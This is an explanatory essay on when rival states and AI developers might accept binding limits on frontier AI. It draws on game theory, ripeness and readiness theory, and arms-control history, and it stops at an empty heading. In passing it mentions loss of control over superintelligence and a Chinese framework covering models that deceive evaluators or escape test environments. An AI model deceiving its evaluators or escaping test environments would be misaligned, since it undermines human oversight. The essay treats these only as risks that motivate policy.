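# When rival states and developers agree to binding safety limits on frontier AI

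## What would be agreed, by whom, and why does timing matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work to build their successors. A binding limit on frontier AI is a restriction on development that parties must keep, with a way to detect breaches and a penalty for them. Examples include a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model and a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a defined kind of development until stated conditions are met. As of December 2026, no such limit binds the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models.

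The case for limits starts from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all economically and militarily relevant work. Losing control of such a system would hurt the country that built it as well as its rivals. But the potential rewards are also very large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates of up to $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and adds that whoever gets there first might also gain military and diplomatic power. Each party therefore weighs a danger it would share with everyone against an advantage it hopes to keep for itself. As long as the advantage looks larger, it has reason to race, developing AI as fast as possible and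 giving up some safety work to do so.

### Who would have to agree

The United States has most of the AI hardware. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The US government also uses export controls to restrict which advanced chips Chinese buyers can get. It has less control over what American companies do inside their laboratories. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has proposed giving independent evaluators continuing access to training, but no American rule requires this, as the analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

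Chinese rules already apply to training. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass security assessments before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. A newer Chinese framework covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, though Zhao stresses that it is guidance without legal force. China also has leverage through raw materials. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. China is weaker in chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

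Developers would also be parties to the agreement. They decide what to train and know what their unreleased models can do. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts for 2025, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11. The same count gives the United States 50 models and China 30. Akimitsu, using a different Epoch AI sample, counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models for that year, so the order of the two countries depends on which models are included. Both are far ahead of all other countries in either count. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an agreement among laboratories alone would leave the rest available to others.

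Other states matter because parts of the AI supply chain are located there. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan fabricates about 92% of leading-edge logic chips, and two South Korean firms and one American firm supply all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. AI researchers are more widely spread, with Switzerland and Singapore having the most per head. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy models there. It is unclear whether such states could use a supply-chain chokepoint to constrain Washington or Beijing; the essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has tested this strategy empirically.

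A pause that leaves out some countries may last only until a developer in one of them catches up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next contender might take a couple of years. The figures are rough, and the researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour a halt. But the estimates explain why most proposals begin with the American and Chinese governments and then bring in others.

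### From a pledge to a moratorium

The weakest commitment is a voluntary pledge, because a company that drops one loses little beyond some reputation. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

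A dialogue commits governments to meet. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to one called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel goes a little further by committing each side to tell the other when something goes wrong, for instance when an AI agent breaks into computers across the border. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo explained that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the news on, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

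Under shared standards, the parties agree on how to test models and what results should cause alarm, but each still decides how to respond. Only a verified limit restricts development itself. It combines a rule, such as a cap on training computation, with verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is complying. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap leaves room for progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. A moratorium tries to close that gap. The draft moratorium by Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit large training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

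Few observers expect the two governments to get that far soon. After the September summit, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argued in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express) that crisis communication was the most feasible step. He listed common testing methods next, then rules on who may use the most dangerous models. None of these steps would limit the pace of development.

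### Willing to talk, to sign, to comply

A party can be ready for one of these but not the others. Talking commits a party to little, and parties do it for many reasons. The political scientist I. William Zartman notes in *Ripeness* (2000) that parties may negotiate to rest and rearm or to respond to outside pressure, and that at the outset even they may be unable to separate their sincere motives from the others. Talks can also fail to address their intended subject. When American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites this mismatch as a warning.

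Signing an agreement means accepting a written text that others can cite later. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Compliance also requires administrative capacity. A government that has signed must get private companies to obey, so it needs agencies with the expertise to evaluate models and the authority to act on what they find. Without such agencies, the endorsement of leaders "produces a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Compliance also has to last. Finke expects reputation to be the main thing holding a great power to its word, unless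 signatories can physically halt one another's development. He also recommends letting states withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because states that see a way to leave are more willing to join, although such a clause also makes the commitment easier to end.

The three need not come in order. A company may slow down without an agreement. A government may sign before it has any inspectors, or it may be willing to hold back but refuse to sign because it doesn't trust the other side.

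### Why a promise to stop may not hold

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can put that doubt in numbers. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. The concept identifies outcomes that would last once reached, but it does not predict which one the friends will reach.

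Abraham and colleagues apply this to a contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or to race. One of them builds AGI first and receives *A*; the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. And if either races, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The expected payoffs are:

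- both restrain: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- race alone: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- restrain alone: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*
- both race: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*

For illustration, let *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, and suppose first that both countries put the cost of racing at 0.8. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

| Cost of racing 0.8 | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
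|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 7, 7 | 5.0, 7.4 |
| State 1 races | 7.4, 5.0 | 6.2, 6.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 7.4 by racing and 7 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 6.2 by racing and 5.0 by holding back. The only equilibrium is that both race and get 6.2, when both could have had 7. If they promised each other to stop, each would break the promise even if it fully trusted the other to keep its word, because racing would still give it 7.4 instead of 7. If a country caught racing alone lost more than 0.4 as a penalty, it would no longer gain by cheating on a partner that kept its promise.

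Change one number. Both countries now believe that racing costs 2.

| Cost of racing 2 | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 7, 7 | 3.8, 6.2 |
| State 1 races | 6.2, 3.8 | 5.0, 5.0 |

This is a coordination game with more than one equilibrium, and the players' difficulty is arriving at the same one. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 7 from holding back and 6.2 from racing, so a promise to stop can hold without any penalty. If its rival races, the country gets 5.0 from racing and 3.8 from holding back, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and with these numbers it should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its rival will too.

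People disagree about which table describes the real contest. Many opponents of a pause assume the first when they argue that rivals will not stop if we do. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue for the second, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence endangers the winner too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where their table gives a country a payoff of 5 when neither races and only 3 when it races alone. The answer depends on whether a country that raced alone and won would gain enough to make up for the danger it had brought on itself. Abraham and colleagues leave that open, and in their model it depends on how the countries perceive the risk and the prize. The model is deliberately simple, with two equal players who see the same payoffs.

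A further complication, according to Reddy, is that competition keeps companies from slowing down, and countries face the same problem with one another. A government can change its own companies' payoffs by law, but there is no authority above the United States and China to do the same for them.

### The right proposal or the right moment

Zartman distinguishes two approaches to negotiation. The older one holds that agreement depends on the substance of the proposals. Parties settle when someone finds terms both can accept, either by splitting the difference or through a formula that leaves each better off. On this view, if rivals haven't agreed on AI limits, they need a better proposal, with fairer terms and more reliable inspection.

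The other approach emphasizes timing. It holds that parties settle only when they are ready. For Zartman, this means that their attempts to get what they want on their own have failed and they find themselves in a painful predicament, which he calls a mutually hurting stalemate. They then take up proposals that have usually "been in the air for a long time" but only now appear attractive. On this view, substance still matters, but good terms achieve nothing until the parties are ready. Readiness makes serious negotiation possible but does not guarantee its success.

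The two tables partly support both camps. While the parties believe they are in the situation the first table describes, better wording will not make a bare promise hold, and they have little reason to accept inspections and penalties that would take away an advantage they want. Once they believe they are in the second, terms matter a great deal, because inspection can give each side the confidence it lacks. So far, readiness seems to have been scarcer than proposals. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, and a statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement. They conceded that the political will for it did not exist, but wanted a text to be ready when that changed.

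Waiting carries its own risk, though. The same researchers warn that the longer an arrangement takes, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and bottlenecks in chip supply are to loosen, and verification depends on neither happening. The parties could become willing to accept a limit only after they can no longer check it. Much therefore depends on what makes these governments and companies ready to agree, and when.

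## When do opponents become willing to negotiate?

Diplomats have long judged, usually by instinct, whether a conflict is "ripe" for settlement. Zartman wanted to identify what they were sensing, so he developed his ripeness theory in a book about African conflicts and set it out as six propositions in a 2000 chapter. Most of the propositions concern when adversaries begin to negotiate in earnest.

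### Six propositions about ripeness

Zartman holds that ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin. The parties or a mediator must also act on a ripe moment, and sometimes nobody does. He therefore claims only that serious talks will not start if a required condition is missing, and does not claim to forecast when a conflict will ripen.

His second proposition defines a conflict as ripe when both sides perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. In a stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory without suffering more harm than it would accept. The stalemate must also hurt both sides, though not necessarily to the same degree or in the same way, because parties can live with a comfortable deadlock for years. Seeing a way out doesn't require having a particular solution in mind, but each side must believe that negotiation could produce one and that the other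 side is also willing to look for it.

Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau, with no relief in sight, and a recent or approaching catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly get much worse. He thinks a stalemate is most effective at making parties willing to negotiate when such a catastrophe gives them a deadline or a warning. But the definition doesn't require a catastrophe, so parties can in principle become ready without one.

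The third proposition is that a hurting stalemate depends only on what the parties perceive. Two armies may be exhausted and evenly matched, but there is no hurting stalemate while one command still expects to win next spring. If both sides believe they are trapped, the stalemate exists even if the evidence for it is flimsy. This makes ripeness hard to observe from outside. Zartman's fourth proposition is that observers can infer it when leaders express pain and a sense of impasse, evidence such as casualties or costs supports what they say, and the same leaders suggest that a deal is possible. The fifth is that mediators can turn a ripe moment into talks, or persuade parties to recognise a predicament they have not yet admitted.

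According to Zartman's sixth proposition, pain can bring parties into talks, but for the talks to succeed they also need a "mutually enticing opportunity", a settlement that each side prefers to the status quo. In a later essay, *Ripeness revisited*, he explains that parties who only want relief tend to agree on a ceasefire and leave the dispute unsettled. The ceasefire is likely to break down as soon as one side again thinks it can win, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975. An AI agreement based only on fear would have a similar weakness, because a technical breakthrough could convince one signatory that it could win after all.

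Zartman would like to think that an attractive offer could start talks without the pain of a stalemate, but he found few examples. One was the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East.

### What each side came to believe in Angola and El Salvador

In the 1980s South African troops occupied Namibia and fought in neighbouring Angola, where Cuban troops supported the Angolan army. Chester Crocker, the US Assistant Secretary of State for Africa, spent years seeking a deal in which Cuban troops would leave Angola, South African troops would leave Namibia, and Namibia would become independent. The parties did not want this deal until long after its outline was available.

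Crocker dates the turning point to the second half of 1987, when both sides escalated. Around Cuito Cuanavale, in south-eastern Angola, the South African forces and the Angolan army with its Cuban allies both tried and failed to move the front line. Large Cuban reinforcements at the end of the year did not change the position. In December, Crocker still found the climate unfavourable. By a meeting at the end of January 1988, he thought the negotiation was about to change for good, and in early May he brought Angola, Cuba and South Africa together in London. Further clashes in south-western Angola also ended in a draw, and he judged that by late June they had confirmed "a precarious military stalemate".

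The South Africans had found that they could not break the Angolan and Cuban defence, and the war had begun to lose them support at home. Zartman and de Soto note in *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook for mediators, that the white minority began to pay attention when the bodies of white soldiers came back from Angola in 1985 and 1986. Angola and Cuba had found that reinforcements did not bring them victory either. The London talks opened before the last battles, so the order of events fits the theory less neatly. Crocker describes the stalemate as both a reflection and a cause of political decisions, so the fighting may have confirmed a change of mind that had already begun.

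In El Salvador, the shift towards negotiation centred on an offensive in November 1989. The rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) launched their largest attack of the war and entered the main cities, including the capital, but could not dislodge the government. The fighting defeated neither side but left both without a plan for winning. According to Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, the rebels had been lowering their expectations since 1988 and suspected that time was not entirely on their side, and they now saw that they could not set off a popular uprising. He recorded that the government's right wing and the country's elites, in turn, saw that the army could not protect them, let alone crush the insurgents.

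Mediators wrote these accounts after the negotiations had succeeded. De Soto used Zartman's vocabulary, writing that the offensive "codified the existence of a mutually hurting stalemate", and the two men later wrote their handbook together. The accounts are good evidence that practitioners find the concept useful, but weaker evidence of what commanders privately believed at the time.

### Measuring each side separately

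Zartman treats ripeness as a condition that a pair of opponents either meets or does not. The psychologist Dean Pruitt instead treats it as a matter of degree and measures it separately for each party. In his readiness theory, described in *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (Pruitt, 2005), a party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will work. Motivation grows when a party sees that it is not winning, and grows further when it sees that it is losing. It also grows when the party finds the harm or risks from the conflict intolerable. Pressure from powerful outsiders can add to readiness, and strong enough pressure can push even a pessimistic party into talks.

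This version better fits some conflicts, such as those where one side is desperate for a settlement and the other is only mildly interested, because an analyst doesn't have to declare the conflict ripe or unripe. It also explains why exploratory conversations often begin long before formal talks, which require more readiness. Cantekin, in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, suggests using readiness theory to understand each party and then ripeness theory to see whether both are ready at the same time.

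South Africa shows how motivation and optimism can build up separately. In the late 1980s the white government faced revolts in the black townships, debilitating strikes, and international sanctions that had caused a financial crisis. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, finds that more and more white leaders came to see the African National Congress (ANC) as the only organisation that could relieve these pressures. ANC leaders, including Nelson Mandela, had concluded that they could not defeat the government militarily and needed white cooperation to gain an equal place in a new political order. According to Zartman and de Soto, by 1990 the new leader, F. W. de Klerk, saw that his government could no longer give the white minority security and prosperity, control the black majority or claim international legitimacy, and that the consequences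 of these failures were getting worse.

Optimism came from secret conversations. An executive of a British mining company arranged meetings in England between ANC officers and white academics who were close to the government. The ANC officers said they wanted an end to apartheid and equal votes for all. The academics did not reject this but asked about property, culture and political rights under majority rule, and were reassured on most points. Meanwhile Mandela, still in prison, held about 50 meetings with members of the government. Pruitt thinks having two channels helped, because the same message was easier to believe when it came through both, and because one channel could continue if the other failed. After three years the government recognised the ANC and freed political prisoners, and formal negotiations followed.

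Pruitt emphasizes what he calls positive interdependence, in which each party needs the other's help as well as an end to its attacks. He contrasts South Africa with Northern Ireland, where the British government and the unionists had nothing to gain from Sinn Féin and the Irish Republican Army except an end to their fighting. The main contacts in Northern Ireland went through a chain of intermediaries for about nine years and remained cold. The comparison is suggestive, but Pruitt studied only three conflicts, and the parties reached an agreement in all of them (the Israeli-Palestinian one held for about seven years). Without cases in which similar contacts failed to produce an agreement, it is hard to tell how much the contacts contributed.

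In both theories, successful talks also depend on leaders who can get their own side to accept a deal. Zartman once included a valid spokesman for each party in the definition of ripeness. He later removed it because it concerns how a party is organised rather than what it perceives, but he still considers strong, representative leadership necessary for productive talks. Pruitt also looks at the factions behind the leaders, and considers a conflict ripe to the extent that a "central coalition" of people ready to negotiate extends across both sides. The better organised the extremists are, the broader that coalition must be to absorb or neutralise them. Zartman reports that Stephen Stedman, who studied the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, found that a new leader may perceive a stalemate where the predecessor saw none, and that leaders may fear domestic rivals more than the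 enemy.

### Tests and objections

Zartman lists many case studies that found the concept useful. Amer (2007) was less favourable in *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict*, which looked for a hurting stalemate at three levels of the war in Cambodia, from Vietnam's intervention in late 1978 to the peace agreements of October 1991. Inside Cambodia, a government that Vietnam had installed faced a coalition of opponents. In the region, Vietnam faced the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Globally, the Soviet Union supported one side, and China and the United States the other.

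Amer found a military stalemate inside Cambodia after the last Vietnamese troops left in September 1989, but neither side's situation was unbearable. In mid-1991, China and Vietnam were repairing their relations, and each Cambodian side had reason to fear losing its patron. Between June and September, the Cambodian sides settled the main disputes that had blocked agreement for months. Amer cautiously concludes that the prospect of a hurting stalemate may have moved them. The outside powers had reached their own understanding a year earlier, and he found no hurting stalemate among them. They wanted Cambodia off the agenda because their relations were improving. Overall, he concludes that the theory has no explanatory value in this case.

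Amer tested the stalemate but not the way out, so the test is only partial. But the finding about the outside powers matters for AI because it suggests that great powers may settle a dispute that isn't hurting them if they come to want better relations more than victory.

Statistical evidence is also mixed. In *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars*, Pechenkina and Thomas (2020) used monthly data on 63 pairs of governments and rebel groups that fought in Africa between 1997 and 2010. They compared battle outcomes with the timing of rebel proposals to negotiate and of formal talks. More drawn battles brought rebel proposals sooner, as the theory would predict, but only rebel gains predicted formal talks. This is probably because rebels see an opportunity in a deadlock, while governments can tolerate one and respond only when they start to lose ground.

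A defender of Zartman could reply that battle data don't measure what either side believed. Rebel gains might be what convinces a government that it is stuck, and Zartman describes ripeness as a moment when the stronger side is losing its advantage and the weaker side is gaining. Still, the results show that a deadlock can affect the two sides very differently.

A more basic objection is that the theory is circular, a charge Zartman attributes to critics including Roy Licklider and Marieke Kleiboer. If we call a conflict ripe only because negotiation worked, then ripeness cannot explain why it worked. Zartman replies that his critics confuse ripeness with its results. Researchers can look for signs of the perceptions that define ripeness, such as leaders' statements, whether or not talks follow. Kleiboer proposed replacing ripeness with the parties' "willingness", but Zartman answers that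 this keeps the perception and drops the stalemate that causes it.

His reply works in principle, but researchers have trouble following it. Amer, for instance, dated the Cambodian parties' fear of a hurting stalemate from the diplomatic activity and agreements that the fear was supposed to explain. The word "serious" also leaves a loophole, because a supporter of the theory can dismiss any talks that open before a conflict looks ripe as insincere. Zartman concedes that, apart from circular definitions, nothing indicates when a party will switch from trying to break out of a stalemate to giving in. O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, examines the six propositions using Northern Ireland and concludes that both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective to support prediction. Readiness theory has a similar limitation, since it explains past peace processes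 better than it predicts the timing of new ones.

To test the theory fairly for AI, analysts would have to record what leaders believe about their costs and chances of winning, and define what counts as serious talks, before negotiations begin. If serious talks opened while both governments still expected to win, the theory would have failed.

Critics also worry that officials will use unripeness as an excuse to do nothing. Crocker answers that a lack of ripeness "does not tell us to walk away and do nothing" but helps to identify obstacles and manage the problem until a settlement is possible. Zartman and de Soto agree, and advise a mediator who cannot ripen a conflict to stay available until the parties are ready to listen. Crocker's experience in southern Africa supports this view, since he had an outline and a channel in place when the parties changed their minds.

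### Does the theory fit an AI race?

No published work appears to apply ripeness theory to frontier AI, so applying it there means inferring from wars to a technological competition. Leicht may come closest in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, using the 1922 naval treaty to argue that sound proposals achieve little until political incentives shift.

The most obvious difficulty is that an AI race may have a winner. Zartman's parties negotiate because they cannot win, whereas the Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl calls the idea of a single finish line and a single victor misleading. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the previous administration saw a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win. That is closer to a plateau,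 because a leader who can never finish has to keep up the effort to stay ahead. It would be a hurting stalemate only if the leader found that effort painful. A competition that brings in revenue and prestige could instead remain what Zartman calls a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate" for a long time.

Victory could also lose its appeal if a government believed that it could finish first but that doing so would not protect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race of this kind between two blocs, in which one may win but a catastrophe such as loss of control or a great-power war would severely harm both. The trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* rests on the same idea. A leader who accepted it would have no winning strategy left, much like the FMLN after its offensive, but would have reached that point through argument rather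 than a failed attempt to win.

Some scholars do not require a stalemate. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, lists three separate reasons to start negotiating: escaping a hurting stalemate, avoiding an impending catastrophe and realising an enticing opportunity. A looming catastrophe can therefore be reason enough for De Dreu, whereas Zartman thinks it only strengthens an existing stalemate. De Dreu's version is easier to apply to AI, but it loses much of what made Zartman's theory restrictive and therefore testable.

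The game theory differs too. Zartman describes ripening as a change in perception, in which the parties stop seeing their situation as a prisoner's dilemma and start seeing it as a game of chicken. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who expects the other to keep going does better to swerve. The model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon cannot become a game of chicken, however harmful racing is, because a country that holds back alone still bears the full risk of its rival's race. With the numbers used earlier, that country gives up 1.2 in expected prize. Holding back alone would make sense only if it reduced the danger to the country by more than that, and the model assumes no reduction.

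In that model, fear of the race never gives a country a reason to stop first. The way out therefore matters more for AI than in a war where a desperate party can gain by backing down. It may also be available only for a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

Another difference is that most of the harm from frontier AI lies in the future. Zartman considers preventive settlement unpromising because pain usually has to build up before parties recognise it. His main exception is South Africa, where he sees the negotiations of 1990 to 1994 as a response to an impending catastrophe rather than to current casualties. Leaders on both sides feared a full civil war and negotiated before one could begin, which makes South Africa the theory's closest precedent for an AI agreement.

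The precedent is weaker for AI, though, because white South Africans were already living with strikes, sanctions and a financial crisis, and could project from these to something worse. Governments considering a superintelligence that does not yet exist have less to project from. Finke points to the same gap when he compares AI with nuclear weapons. Many signatories of nuclear agreements can be presumed to have firmly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. His analysis assumes that states willing to negotiate over AI would already share a comparable conviction, whereas ripeness theory is about how they would come to hold it.

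Part of the danger also comes from the technology rather than the opponent. In Angola each army caused the other's pain and could end it by withdrawing. If an American company lost control of a system, no Chinese concession could undo the damage. This could make agreement easier, because shared alarm about AI need not increase hatred of the rival, whereas the pain of war often does. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In May 2026, officials said that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. However, an emergency channel requires much less readiness, in Pruitt's terms, than a limit.

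A technological danger can also give governments reasons not to seek an agreement. A government may decide to manage the danger through domestic rules, or conclude that the safest course is to build the most capable defences first. The danger also doesn't end the rivalry. At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to participants, Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. A shared catastrophe in Zartman's sense requires both sides to perceive the danger, so there isn't one if either side regards the danger as a pretext.

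Pruitt's work suggests where the missing trust might come from. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a network of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, known as Track Two. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in some of them, credits years of such conversations with preparing the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These meetings resemble the South African ones, but the South African participants also had something to exchange. If the United States and China offer each other only to stop racing, their position looks more like Northern Ireland. Shared safety research or warnings about dangerous incidents would give each side something beyond the other's restraint.

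Ripeness and readiness theory concentrate on two parties, while frontier AI involves governments, companies and suppliers in other countries. Amer's study of Cambodia shows that parties at different levels of a conflict can become ready to negotiate at different times and for different reasons. In an AI race, a president might come to fear the outcome while the leading companies still expected to profit from it, or the companies might want a common limit before either government did. Developers are well organised and control the work that an agreement would restrict. By Pruitt's reasoning, a president would need a broad coalition at home to keep a limit in place if developers opposed it.

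## What made earlier rivals accept limits when they did?

Zartman built his theory from wars. Frontier AI has closer parallels in cases where rivals were competing to build or sell something and considered limiting it. Debates about AI often cite five agreements and one failure:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.
- The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed.
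- The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- The SALT I agreements of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, sharply restricted defences against such missiles.
- The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

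| Case | Cost of continuing, and who felt it | Did a side expect to win? | What made a deal checkable or cheap? | Recent shock | Length of talks and earlier drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Warship budgets; Japan and Britain most | The US could, but Congress balked at the price | Battleships were hard to hide; no inspectors | Recession after a world war | 12 weeks; secret US plan |
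| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Mostly a future danger | The US had a monopoly; Moscow was working to end it | Little: it needed inspectors and penalties without a veto | Atomic bombings of 1945 | About 6 months to the main vote; US report |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout; publics worldwide | Both militaries still saw gains from testing | No inspectors, because it omitted underground tests | Cuban missile crisis | 12 days, after years of talks; limited ban first raised in 1959 |
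| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Spending that bought little safety; both | Neither could protect its population | Satellites | None comparable | 2.5 years; earlier discussions |
| Montreal, 1987 | Ozone loss; everyone, slowly | No race to win, but firms feared losing sales | Few producers; substitutes in prospect | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | 9 months; 1985 framework |
| INF, 1987 | New US missiles near Soviet territory; a strained Soviet economy | Moscow's hopes of blocking the US missiles had failed | On-site inspection; a ban on a whole class | War scare of 1983 | 6 years with a break; US proposal of 1981 |

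### Who was paying, and who could still win

The naval race cost money that Japan and Britain could not easily spare. Japan's naval budget rose more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of national spending, according to the historian John Maurer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In 1921 the Japanese economy shrank by more than 8% and the British economy by 9.7%. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted to keep the world's strongest navy, but in December 1920 he warned his colleagues that a race with the United States would pit them against the greatest resources in the world.

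The United States could have won that naval race. President Warren Harding wanted a big navy and told a journalist off the record that America would race if the other powers refused limits. But Congress had voted overwhelmingly for talks, and the public did not want to pay for more warships. This can fit Zartman's definition of a stalemate, since winning would have cost more than Americans would accept, although the president was still prepared to compete. A leading power may therefore accept limits even when its government thinks it could win.

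Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, is sceptical of what the Washington Naval Treaty achieved. He argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had said there was no chance of building the fleet he had planned, so he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

But some of Costlow's own evidence suggests that the treaty did more than that. Japan's navy considered a fleet 70% the size of the American one essential. Japan accepted 60% because its leaders feared that a failed conference would set off a much fiercer race that they could not win. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Japan could not afford to match American building, but stopping would have been much harder if the Americans had carried on. Each government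 wanted to stop if the others did too, which is closer to the coordination game described earlier than to a prisoner's dilemma.

In the ozone case, the pressure on companies came partly from regulators. CFCs, which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, damaged the ozone layer. Ozone loss would let through more ultraviolet light and cause more skin cancer, but this harm was spread over the whole world and many decades. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and American producers were more immediately worried that further national rules would bind them but not their European competitors. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits. It was also well placed to sell substitutes.

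The INF Treaty depended more on a change of leader. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks two years later when the missiles began to arrive. Costlow points out that Reagan's approach changed little between 1983 and 1987, while Soviet politics changed dramatically under Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev had inherited a stagnant economy and a policy that had failed to keep the American missiles out. Stedman's finding about new leaders in Rhodesia seems to apply to this case too.

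### Does a crisis produce agreement?

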